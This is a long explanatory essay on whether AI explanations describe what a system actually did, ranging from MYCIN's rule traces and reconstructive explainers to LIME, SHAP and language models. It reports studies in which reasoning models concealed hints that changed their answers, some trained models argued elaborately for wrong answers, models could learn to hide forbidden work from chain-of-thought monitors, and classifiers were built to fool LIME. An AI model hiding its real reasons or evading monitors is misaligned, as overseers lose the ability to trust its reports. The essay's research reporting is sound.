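The researchers acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample. They chose so few because each rater had to study ten complicated histories and judge 100 prescriptions. They say tests on several hundred other cases confirmed the program's competence. Several of the researchers had built MYCIN, and Clancey recalls that Yu and Fagan had added most of the meningitis rules. The blinding and the independent choice of cases reduced the risk that their involvement would bias the results.

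The study tested MYCIN's prescriptions but not its rules or explanations. The raters never saw why MYCIN had chosen a drug, so a good prescription could have come from poor reasoning. A faulty rule about an uncommon infection could also have gone unnoticed if none of the ten patients had that infection. The study could support trust in MYCIN's advice on similar cases, but a physician could not use it to judge whether the particular rule on the screen was right.

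### Did every rule have an author with a good reason?

People wrote MYCIN's rules using knowledge that did not all come from one person. Yu and colleagues trace the meningitis knowledge to specialists' experience, supplemented by published case series and hundreds of medical records from three hospitals.

It is harder to say who was responsible for the way the rules worked together. No one chose the order in which MYCIN tried the rules for a goal. Clancey describes how he and a colleague, Jim Bennett, looked at diagrams of the goals in MYCIN and another expert system in 1978 and wondered what the logic behind them was. He had worked on MYCIN for about three years by then. If he had to reconstruct the program's overall plan from a diagram, the people who wrote individual rules probably could not have explained it to a user.

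Some of MYCIN's concepts also became vaguer as people added rules. Clancey's example is "significance", which came to cover both evidence that the patient had an infection and evidence that a culture was not contaminated. The program could still reach correct conclusions, because each rule author only needed to connect some finding to the concept. But a rule author who could defend one rule about significance might not have known what the word meant in the others.

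The second step, that the author had a good reason, is doubtful because the physicians often could not justify their own rules. When they did offer reasons, they answered so slowly and tentatively that Clancey concluded they were not describing steps they consciously followed.

The rules may still have been good. Some may have had no known mechanism to describe. Clancey borrows a classification of causal rules from Szolovits and Pauker that includes empirical associations, which are correlations that nobody can yet explain. The evidence for such a rule is what happened to past patients, and records are a more reliable source for that than the memory of the person who wrote the rule.

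It is therefore safer to assume that a rule worked in its author's experience than that the author could explain it. That experience is still a reason to use the rule, but it is much less helpful to a user who wants to know when to make an exception. If pressed for an explanation, the author might give a plausible reason that had played no part in writing the rule.

### Could a user get the reason?

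The best evidence about how easily people could recover the reasons behind the rules comes from the rebuilding of MYCIN as NEOMYCIN. Clancey reports that working out what the rules and their conditions were for took many hours of consultation with the people who had originally written them, even though he knew the program well. A physician at another hospital with a seriously ill patient would have had neither his knowledge of the program nor access to the rule writers.

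The people who used the explanations most were much better able to supply the reasons behind the rules. In remarks to a panel on human factors, Clancey (2019) recalled that the group used MYCIN's explanation system every day to refine its models of disease and diagnosis. A list of rules was often enough for these users, because they had written the rules or worked with the people who had. It was reasonable to assume that someone within the project could explain why a rule held, but the intended users were outside the project.

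The medical literature could answer some questions, if the user knew where to look. In one of the 1979 cases, the recommended treatment for a fungal infection was a low dose of amphotericin B combined with flucytosine, advice that had then appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. Yu and colleagues rightly count such up-to-date knowledge among MYCIN's strengths, but a physician who looked in a textbook for the reason would not have found it.

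Specialists could also give conflicting answers. All eight raters had published on the disease, but in the case where they split evenly over penicillin, a physician could have heard from one that MYCIN's choice was correct and from another that it was unacceptable.

### A sound rule that did not fit the case

Even a rule with a known author and a good, published reason can fail to fit a patient. Mueller and colleagues paraphrase one MYCIN rule: if a patient has an infection and lives in the San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. The rule was sensible, but it did not cover patients in the Bay Area outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis, whom the fungus had reached on the wind.

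If MYCIN had considered this rule for one of those patients, the physician would have truthfully reported that the patient did not live in the valley, and the rule would have failed. If the physician had then asked about the rule, MYCIN could have accurately replied that it failed because of where the patient lived. The answer would not have suggested that, in this unusual case, the patient's address was a poor guide to whether he had been exposed to the fungus.

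Only a physician who knew why the valley mattered could notice the problem, so judging whether the advice suits the patient depends on knowing why the rule is right. If only the rule's author knows why, the treating physician may not be able to judge the advice.

For this rule, the gap was probably small, because many California physicians would have known why the valley mattered. Mueller and colleagues point out that MYCIN's rules of thumb drew on demographic and physiological facts that users generally knew. A physician would have been less likely to know the reasons behind the five ranges and many certainty factors in the rule about protein in the spinal fluid.

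A better evaluation would not have solved the problem either. Yu and colleagues took their cases from old hospital records, which cannot include infection patterns that emerge later.

### Clancey's second thoughts

By 1993, Clancey had come to doubt that each rule had a single reason that someone could record. The group had originally thought of a rule's support as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He now preferred to call a justification a design rationale, an account that helps people improve a model over time. In his view, people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as they interpret it in new circumstances, so a justification is a later interpretation of the rule rather than proof of it.

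Clancey thought a design rationale should describe what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it. Van Melle's change to the certainty factor calculation has a rationale of this kind. Under the old method, one opposing rule could almost cancel out eight or nine supporting ones, and the new formula prevented this. This rationale explains why the group replaced the old formula but does not prove that the new one is correct.

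Clancey also criticised the idea that building an expert system meant transferring knowledge from experts to a program and then to users. In this view, he suggested, knowledge engineers are like priests who write down the word from above and hand it to ordinary people as commandments. He objected that the view left out how much the builders had contributed. Between 1975 and 1977, for example, they put considerable effort into creating and testing different ways to represent several cultures taken from one part of the body at different times. Clancey had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he later thought it would have been more accurate to call them the group's representations of what Shortliffe and two other doctors knew.

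If the rules are a model that people made, a user needs to know things about them that justifying each rule would not cover. For example, Clancey wanted students to learn where NEOMYCIN's classification of diseases came from, how experts disagreed about it and settled their disagreements, and when it was misleading. Looking back, he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and explain why it failed. They would have learned about the program's limits as well as about medicine.

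Clancey's later view is most convincing for choices such as how to classify diseases or how strong to make a rule, where the builders could reasonably have chosen differently. It applies less well to the facts behind a rule, such as whether tetracycline discolours children's teeth, because these do not depend on who is asking. A user could look up these facts, but would have to judge for each unusual patient whether they justified following the rule.

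### Human experts rely on authority too

It would be unfair to expect MYCIN to justify its advice more fully than any other source of medical advice does. A specialist who recommends a drug to a colleague usually gives a brief reason without going through the chemistry. Textbooks often give a dose without the studies behind it. The human prescribers in the 1979 study could use any reference book, and the raters did not ask them to justify what they found there.

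Mueller and colleagues also argue that every model must leave out the reasons why some of its associations are correct. Some causes are poorly understood, as with the effects of experimental cancer drugs, and others involve too much detail, such as how an antibiotic acts on a living cell. MYCIN's explanations stopped earlier than XPLAIN's, but both ultimately relied on an outside source.

Testing can also give people a reason to trust advice without an explanation. A physician who knew the results of the 1979 study had better grounds for following MYCIN's advice on meningitis than one who had only read the rules. In 2019, Clancey argued that an explanation module would not have prevented the Boeing 737 Max 8 from crashing, and that the methods of design, certification and training were inadequate for such automated systems.

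Relying on outside authority is reasonable, provided that the authority has checked the thing in question. Mueller and colleagues warn that telling users a system was based on the advice of the country's best physicians may persuade them to adopt it without genuinely justifying that choice. The raters in 1979 checked the drugs that MYCIN, with the rules it had at the time, chose for ten patients with meningitis. Yu and colleagues describe frequent additions and changes to the rules as one of the program's strengths, but each change made the study a less certain guide to what the program would recommend.

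A human specialist can also reconsider a case after hearing that something about it is odd. MYCIN could use an unusual fact only if someone had already written a rule that mentioned it.

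## Whether an explanation describes what the system did

The complaints about MYCIN's explanations so far have mostly concerned omissions. The explanations were usually true of the program. If MYCIN printed RULE037 when a physician asked why it was asking a question, the interpreter was using RULE037 at that moment. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. People also want explanations they can understand, and sometimes ones that will persuade somebody, but an explanation can be faithful, understandable or persuasive without being the other two.

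The old digitalis advisor's explanations could be faithful to what the program did but almost unintelligible. In one of Swartout's examples, the program reports that it added myxedema, a thyroid disease, to a list of "present and correctable conditions" and removed it from a list of "degradable conditions". The code had done exactly this, but these steps were only record keeping, and a physician would have learned nothing about the dose from them.

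An explanation can also be designed to persuade. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, show how the Program Enhancement Advisor planned its text partly to persuade the user to replace `setq` with `setf`. Its knowledge base held many differences between the two commands, and the advisor chose the one relevant to making the program easier to maintain. That difference was real, but the same planning method would have worked just as smoothly on a false entry in the knowledge base. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, warns that an explanation can leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it.

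An explanation can be a sound argument and still be unfaithful. Suppose a program has the true premise P and four rules: P implies Q, Q implies S, P implies R, and R implies S. It derives S through R. An explanation that goes through Q would start from a true premise, use rules the program contains, and reach the program's conclusion, but it would misdescribe how the program got there. If the rule from R to S is faulty, anyone checking this explanation will look at two other rules and find nothing wrong with them, and the program will make the same mistake in the next case.

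### Why a rule trace is largely faithful

MYCIN's explanation facility translated the same stored rules that the interpreter applied, so there was no separate account of the rules that could differ from them. Swartout likewise says that explanations translated from a program's code stay consistent with the code because they are produced directly from it.

A sceptical user could have tested whether a trace was accurate by deleting a rule and rerunning the consultation. According to the trace for ORGANISM-1, RULE003 raised the certainty of *E. coli* from .55 to .74. If so, the certainty should stay at .55 without RULE003, unless another rule depended on RULE003. The same test works on any program that someone can rerun, by changing one thing and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies it should.

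Moore and Paris put fidelity first among their nine requirements for an explanation facility and insist that the program build its text from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. They rule out templates and ready-made text because nobody can ensure that these still match the program as it develops. MYCIN does not quite meet this standard, since people wrote the English fragments for the functions in its rules. There were only 60 such functions, however, so a programmer could check the fragments one by one.

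Other parts of MYCIN's explanations were less reliable. The trace showed which rules had run, but explaining why a rule had not run also required knowledge of how the interpreter chose its rules. For this, the explanation facility relied on the understanding of the interpreter that programmers had written into its specialists. As Scott and colleagues acknowledge, it did not read the interpreter's code.

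A specialist's built-in account of how the interpreter worked could go out of date, and nothing in the program would have detected this. Suppose someone had changed the interpreter to stop at the first rule that succeeded. The trace would still have shown, correctly, that the later rules never ran. But a specialist written for the old interpreter would have looked for a false condition or an unneeded goal, and might have given the physician a reason unrelated to why those rules didn't run.

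The opening questions were another exception, since MYCIN asked them only because they were on a fixed list. When it answered WHY by describing the importance of a culture's site, it may have given a good reason to ask, and perhaps the programmers' own reason.

MYCIN also answered general questions typed in English. When a user asked why MYCIN asks about fever of unknown origin, the program printed RULE180, which uses the fever as evidence of a heart infection. This answer correctly described the knowledge base but did not show whether RULE180 had prompted the question for any particular patient.

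Ready-made text is the least reliable kind of explanation, because programmers can change the code and forget to update the text. A note that high calcium cuts the dose by a quarter would have been right for the old digitalis advisor but wrong for the XPLAIN version, which used a different multiplier. An explanation translated from the code would have included the new number automatically.

A faithful answer can also mislead by leaving something out. Southwick describes work by Joshi and Webber in which a student asks whether he can drop a course. A bare "no" may be accurate, but a cooperative adviser would add that he can audit the course instead. Listeners tend to assume that a speaker would have mentioned anything relevant. MYCIN's ordinary HOW answers listed the rules that had supported a conclusion and left out the ones that had failed, so a user might have assumed that the program had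 considered no other rules.

### What the names suggest

MYCIN's explanations consisted of words its builders had chosen, and some of those words suggest more than the program did. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about this habit throughout AI and called such names "wishful mnemonics". According to Ireson-Paine's summary, they are one of three mistakes by AI researchers that the paper concentrates on.

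McDermott's example was a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. By using that name, the researcher assumes what he ought to show, and McDermott thought he would probably mislead himself most of all. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements part of understanding. The essay *wishful mnemonics* (2023) describes how Melanie Mitchell later borrowed the phrase for one of the fallacies she finds in thinking about AI.

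McDermott was writing about how programmers fool themselves with names, but an explanation facility also shows those names to users. His test can easily be applied to RULE009 by replacing SAME, GRAM and GRAMNEG with G0012, G0101 and G0102 everywhere in the program. MYCIN would still reach the same conclusions. If the English fragments were replaced as well, its explanations would be just as faithful, but nobody could understand them, because the reader supplies most of the meaning of a term like "gram stain".

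McDermott also gave GOAL as an example, and the MYCIN group used the word too. Some verbs in MYCIN's dialogues are more misleading. When a user asks whether it considered *Bacteroides*, the program answers yes and cites RULE095, which had given that organism a certainty of .7. When a user asks whether it considered the fact that a patient is a compromised host, the program treats this as a question about how its rules used the fact. In these dialogues, "consider" meant only that there was an entry to look up, whereas a physician who considers a diagnosis weighs it against others.

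The word "established" could mislead in a similar way. In the hospital dialogue, MYCIN reports having established that the organism is facultative, although it also has some evidence for the alternative. The certainty factors show this, but they appear only if the physician asks HOW.

The names matter even more when a facility shortens its explanations. Southwick describes BLAH, a 1980 program that let users choose how far down the tree of reasoning an explanation should go. Where the explanation stopped, the user saw only the name of the next procedure. If that name was poorly chosen, the user had no further detail to correct the impression it gave.

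The criticism applies less to MYCIN's medical terms. A physician read the value of GRAM from a laboratory report, and the program's conclusion led to a choice of drug, so the symbol was connected to a real test. Nothing similar connected "consider" or "goal" to what people mean when they use these words about themselves.

### Building a separate explanation for the user

Some researchers thought that explanations stayed too close to the trace. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that existing facilities suited engineers who maintained a system far better than people who wanted its advice, because the explanations were little more than lists of detailed steps. A good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add other information to support the result. Wick and Thompson therefore treated explanation as a separate problem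 and used a separate program to solve it.

Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe how their prototype, REX, worked:

1. The expert system solved the problem and produced a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter decided which clues to pass on.
3. The explainer searched its own knowledge of the subject for concepts that would justify those clues.
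4. Another module put the result into English.

The explainer had to find a causal chain from the input data to the conclusion the expert system had already reached. The expert system itself stayed as it was. Davis had pointed out that programmers had to plan for explanations early in a program's design, and this approach avoided that difficulty in principle.

MYCIN's leukopenia rule linked a low white cell count directly to *E. coli* and two other organisms. A reconstructive explainer could have added that the patient's defences were weakened. This would have given the physician a much better explanation, but it would have included a step MYCIN had not used.

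Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, makes three main arguments for the approach. The first is that human experts explain themselves this way. They can't remember many details of how they solved a problem, so they combine what they do remember with related knowledge, such as textbook information. Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why people's explanations are so good.

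Wick's second argument is that engineers could choose whatever reasoning method worked best, even if users couldn't follow it. If the method was too complicated, the explainer could present a simpler one in its place. Wick also hoped that explaining would improve the reasoning. People often notice a mistake while describing a problem to a colleague, and a separate explainer might likewise find information that the expert system had missed. If the system had learned some of its rules from experience, trying to justify them might reveal exceptions.

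According to Wick, researchers argued heatedly at workshops in 1988 and 1990 about whether explanation deserved to be a primary task. In 1993, most participants at a similar workshop supported the idea. Kühn and Birk (1993) applied the approach to plans for making parts on a lathe. Their paper, *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, describes a tool that constructs possible lines of reasoning that may justify whatever part of the plan the user questions, without relying on the problem-solving trace.

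Such an account may no longer describe the program. Wick himself writes of reconstructing "plausible connections" between the steps the explainer can observe, and these may not be the connections the program made. If the explainer substitutes a simpler method, it describes a procedure that never ran. The two methods agree on the current case because the explainer works from the known conclusion, but the user has no reason to expect them to agree on the next case.

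The objection is most serious when the conclusion is wrong. Suppose a faulty rule leads MYCIN to name *E. coli* in a patient who happens to have a low white cell count. A reconstructive explainer could produce the plausible account about weakened defences, and the physician would never see the faulty rule. A trace would be harder to read, but it would include the rule. A reconstruction could help find the error only if the explainer failed to connect the data with the conclusion and reported that failure.

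The comparison with human experts shows only that people accept reconstructed explanations from one another, not that these explanations are accurate. The physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules often struggled to justify them. A specialist who explains a decision from partial memory and a textbook may describe good medicine but be wrong about how he made the decision.

Wick's article answers part of the objection by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A world explanation is about the subject, such as how the heart works, while a decision explanation is about the steps someone took to solve a problem. A physician who asks why a patient with few white cells might have *E. coli* wants a world explanation, and the reconstructed chain is a good one if the medicine is right, but a physician who asks how the program reached *E. coli* needs the trace. Reconstruction is misleading when a facility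 answers the second question with a world explanation without labelling it as one.

Participants at the 1993 workshop concluded that traces of the system's own method were still useful, mainly for answering comparative questions, such as why it had not reached another conclusion or what would have happened with different data. They also thought that reconstruction could make these traces unnecessary for some users, presumably those who were not trying to repair the system.

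In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues objected to reconstruction because the explainer had to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning, not because they worried about faithfulness. Their program, the Security Assistant, recommended ways to protect computer systems. While it reasoned, it filled in a second, simpler description of the problem, and the explanation facility wrote its text from that description.

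In one example, the assistant recommended security measures to protect a data file. The explanation was that the measures prevent illegal logins, which could give someone illegal access and let them modify the file directly to substitute false data. Because the assistant built the description during the run, the explanation was more closely tied to the program's reasoning than one from REX.

The description used for explanations was still a simplification. In the rules, the relation between a defence and a type of damage had five parts, including where the defence was, where it worked, and which other kinds of damage would cancel it. The description kept only the defence and the damage, leaving out details a user would have needed to know when a defence might fail. The designers chose this simplification after studying how an expert explained the assistant's reasoning to people outside the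 field.

### Explanations written by language models

A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, has no equivalent of the history tree. If a user asks how it reached an answer, it generates the reply the same way it generates any other text. Its training text includes many explanations written by people, so the reply will usually be clear and plausible, whether or not it matches the computation that produced the answer.

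Reasoning models are a more difficult case. Before they answer, they write out their working, called a chain of thought, which looks like a trace. The model uses what it has written so far to produce the rest, so the working can affect the answer, while a later explanation cannot. But something in the question can influence the model without appearing in the chain of thought.

In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how often this happens. Their method resembles deleting a rule from MYCIN and running it again, except that they added something to the input.

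1. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked the question again with a hint that pointed to a particular option. In some versions, a Stanford professor favoured that option. In others, the hint was in the question's metadata, or the prompt claimed that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.
3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
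4. They checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint, and corrected the results for switches that could have happened by chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. For the hint about unauthorised access, Claude acknowledged it 41% of the time and R1 19%. The unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

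Chen's group also trained models on tasks that rewarded them for following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of the prompts. In five of the six tasks, they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and some wrote elaborate arguments for the wrong answer. A reader who had only the written reasoning would have seen a mistaken argument and missed the actual reason for the answer.

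The experiment shows that the models' working often omitted something that had changed the answer. It doesn't show that the reasons they gave had no effect. A model that acknowledged the hint could also have omitted other influences. Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages may not hold for current ones.

Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation with its internal workings. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum, while the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95.

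When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct and easy to follow, but it does not match what the researchers found. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of it, while developing its own method during training. Its explanation is reconstructive in Wick's sense, except that no designer decided to build a reconstructive explanation and nothing labelled it as one.

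Lindsey's group traced the two paths through a simplified replacement for the model, so their explanation could also be unfaithful to the model in places. They also caution that their methods give satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

These failures may be less common when a model needs its written working to reach the answer. A model can use a hint that gives away the answer, or add two small numbers, without writing any intermediate steps. Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, also from 2025. They distinguish working that rationalises an answer from working that the model needs to compute it.

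When researchers made a forbidden task hard enough to require written steps, the models generally revealed what they were doing. The models could learn to hide it, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor that read their steps. This is a good reason to trust the written steps more for a hard problem than for an easy one. Even on a hard problem, a hint that required no written steps could affect the answer without appearing in the text.

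## Finding the logic of a learned classifier

A program can answer questions from a record of its rules only if it has rules. A person could write a small classifier as two rules, "if A and B, then yes" and "if C, then yes". A trained network could give the same output for all eight combinations of A, B and C using a single unit that counts true as 1 and false as 0, computes A + B + 2C, and outputs "yes" if the total is at least 2.

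Suppose A, B and C are all true and both programs keep a complete, readable record of what they do. The rule program records that its first rule succeeded because A and B were true. The unit records that 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which is at least 2. Somebody wrote the rule to mean something, but nobody wrote a counterpart to it in the unit. To learn from the unit that A and B are enough without C, a person has to try out combinations or do some algebra.

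A neural network consists of many units in layers, each adding up weighted numbers from the layer before. Training adjusts the weights until the network makes few errors on a set of examples, and nobody decides what a unit stands for. A developer can print every weight and every intermediate total. However, Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, concludes that the weights are unlikely to be informative to anyone, whereas a rule trace may or may not be informative to a developer or user. MYCIN's explanation facility looked up its answers, but with a learned classifier, people have to form hypotheses about what the network does and test them, and their conclusions can be wrong.

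### From networks back to rules

Some of the first people to look for the logic of a learned classifier were trying to build expert systems without interviewing experts. Gallant's *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (1987) describes MACIE, a program that used a trained network as its knowledge base. Like MYCIN, MACIE asked for missing facts and justified its conclusions with if-then rules, which Gallant found amusing because the knowledge base contained no such rules.

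One of his small examples has three possible conclusions and three inputs. An input counts as +1 if true and −1 if false. The program multiplies each input by its weight, adds the constant, and picks the conclusion with the highest total.

| Conclusion | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

Suppose the only known input is V2, which is true. G3 then has a total of 4 and G2 has −3, a gap of 7. Because the two unknown inputs affect G2 and G3 similarly, they can change this gap by at most 2, and the program can rule out G2. It then asks about V3, and concludes G1 if V3 is true and G3 if it is false.

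Working through all eight inputs shows that the table is equivalent to three rules. If V3 is true, the conclusion is G1. If V3 is false, the conclusion is G3 when V2 is true and G2 when V2 is false. V1 never changes the conclusion, because it moves all three totals by similar amounts. This would be hard to guess from V1's weights, which are no smaller than most of V2's.

Gallant's main example was a network that diagnosed faults in an imaginary lemonade factory. It used eight unreliable instrument readings and had nine possible diagnoses. After training, it could diagnose a hydrogen problem even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, if the other readings fitted the pattern. Gallant doubted that anyone could have built a comparable system by hand. An expert writing rules would probably have started from the hydrogen gauges, so even the expert might have learned something from an explanation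 of the network's diagnosis.

Eight yes-or-no inputs have 256 combinations, so checking every one is feasible, but thirty inputs have more than a billion. In the 1990s, researchers developed many ways of extracting rules without checking every combination. The motive, according to *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), was that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some ability to explain themselves. Some methods examined the network's internal units one at a time. Alexander and Mozer, for example, converted each unit's weights into a symbolic description.

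Others ignored the inside altogether. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, present TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by asking the network questions:

1. TREPAN replaces the labels in the training examples with the network's own answers, since the aim is to imitate the network, including its mistakes.
2. It chooses a test that separates the network's answers well, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold.
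3. When too few examples reach a branch to choose the next test reliably, it makes up new ones that satisfy all the tests above and has the network classify them.
4. It next expands the branch where the tree disagrees with the network most often, allowing for how many cases reach it.
5. It stops when each branch almost certainly contains one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

Because the tree imitates the network, it needs two scores. Accuracy is how often it gives the correct answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the network. Craven and Shavlik compared their extracted trees with trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data.

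| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | Extracted tree accuracy | Extracted tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Finding DNA promoters, where the copying of a gene begins | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Finding protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Predicting party from votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

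The extracted trees were also small, with about 9 to 12 tests each. On the protein-coding task, the extracted tree had 10 tests, compared with 155 in the C4.5 tree.

The tree is a surrogate model that people read in place of the network. On the promoter task, it gave a different answer from the network in about one case in seven. It cannot explain the network's answer in those cases because it leads to the opposite one. Even when the answers match, the network may have reached its answer in another way. Fidelity in this sense measures how often the outputs agree, which is a weaker property than the faithfulness of MYCIN's trace.

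### Several correct answers to "why?"

Most later methods explain a single decision. Even when the classifier is just "(A and B) or C" and all three features are true, the "yes" has several correct explanations, because people who ask why may want to know different things.

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule did the program use? | Rule trace, if the interpreter stops at the first success | "A and B" |
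| How much did each feature contribute, compared with a case where all three are false? | Shapley values | A 1/6, B 1/6, C 2/3 |
| Which features are enough to guarantee the output? | Minimal sufficient reasons | {A, B} or {C} |
| Would changing any one feature have altered the output? | Counterfactual with one change | No |
| What is the smallest change that would have? | Counterfactual explanation | Make C false, and either A or B as well |

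The trace omits C, although C has the largest Shapley value. The trace and the Shapley values are both correct. The interpreter stopped before it reached the rule about C, so it did not use C in that run. Shapley values depend only on how the output varies with the inputs, so they are the same for the rule program and for the unit that computes A + B + 2C, even though the unit does use C.

The answer about single changes is especially easy to misread because the output has two separate grounds, and either is enough if the other fails. A user who learns that changing A, B or C alone would have made no difference might wrongly conclude that none of the features matters.

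### Local surrogates

A surrogate that imitates a complicated classifier everywhere has to be large or inaccurate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, avoid this by imitating the classifier only around the case to be explained. Their method, LIME, works on any classifier that someone can run. For a classifier that sorts texts, the steps are as follows:

1. LIME represents the text as a list of words, each marked as present or absent. The classifier itself may use something much less readable.
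2. It makes many altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy.
4. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
5. It fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs, limited to a few words.

The words in the linear model and their weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses

ξ(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

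Here *f* is the classifier, *x* is the case, and *G* is the set of allowed simple models. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as using too many words. L measures how badly *g* approximates *f* near *x*, and equals the sum of πₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all the copies *z*. The weight πₓ(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between *x* and *z* grows, at a rate set by the width σ.

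Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right 94% of the time on test data. For one message, the explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME identified the words to check, but somebody who knew the subject still had to recognise that they were a bad reason for the classification.

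These explanations are practical to compute. Using 5,000 altered copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees. It took about ten minutes to explain an image classifier, for which it greyed out patches of the picture instead of deleting words.

The main weakness is that "near" has no natural definition, and the answer can depend heavily on the one chosen. The three-feature classifier is small enough to check this by hand. If all eight combinations count equally, the best linear fit is ¼A + ¼B + ¾C. This ranks C first, which is reasonable, but it predicts 1.25 when all three features are true, although the classifier's output is 1. If σ is so small that effectively only the original case and the three cases with one feature changed count, all four outputs are "yes", so the best fit is a constant 1 and every feature, including C, gets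 a weight of zero.

The result also depends partly on chance, because the copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, including the sampling, and warns against overlooking them. A developer can run LIME repeatedly to see whether the same words come up, which tests stability but not whether a linear model was suitable.

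Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear model will imitate it well. Patches also cannot express some patterns. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that the tint is the reason. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing this to the user, which would expose the poor fit in the three-feature example.

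A dishonest developer can also exploit the copies. In 2020, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real data but not on anything that looked like an artificially altered case. Because LIME mostly ran the classifiers on artificial cases, its explanations could hide the discrimination. The technique also worked, though less reliably, on a common way of estimating Shapley values.

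### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. As a method of explanation, they are a form of feature attribution: the features are the players and the model's output is the payout. *v*(*S*) stands for the output when only the features in the set *S* have their actual values and the rest count as missing. With *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

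φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. An equivalent and simpler description is to add the features one at a time in every possible order, note how much the output rises as each one arrives, and average.

For "(A and B) or C", missing features count as false, so the output starts at 0 and jumps to 1 as soon as the features present are enough for "yes".

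| Order of arrival | Feature that turns the output to "yes" |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | C |
| C, B, A | C |

C is responsible in four of the six orders and A and B in one each, so C's share is 2/3 and A and B have 1/6 each.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the main argument for dividing the credit this way. Lundberg and Lee require three properties of explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up. The numbers must sum to the model's output (once a base value is included), a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Shapley values are the only numbers with all three properties. LIME's linear models belong to the same family, but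 its usual settings don't guarantee these properties, as the prediction of 1.25 shows. Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's fit would produce exact Shapley values if it weighted the altered copies in a particular way. They called their version SHAP.

The theorem applies only once someone has decided what a missing feature means. Most models can't run with a feature removed, so a method has to fill in something. If the baseline is a case where A is already true and B and C are false, then A gets 0 and B and C get 1/2 each. If missing features are instead true or false with equal probability, the average output before anything is known is 5/8, and the remaining 3/8 divides into 1/12 for A, 1/12 for B and 5/24 for C. All of these attributions satisfy the theorem, and a user who sees only the numbers can't tell how the method treated missing features.

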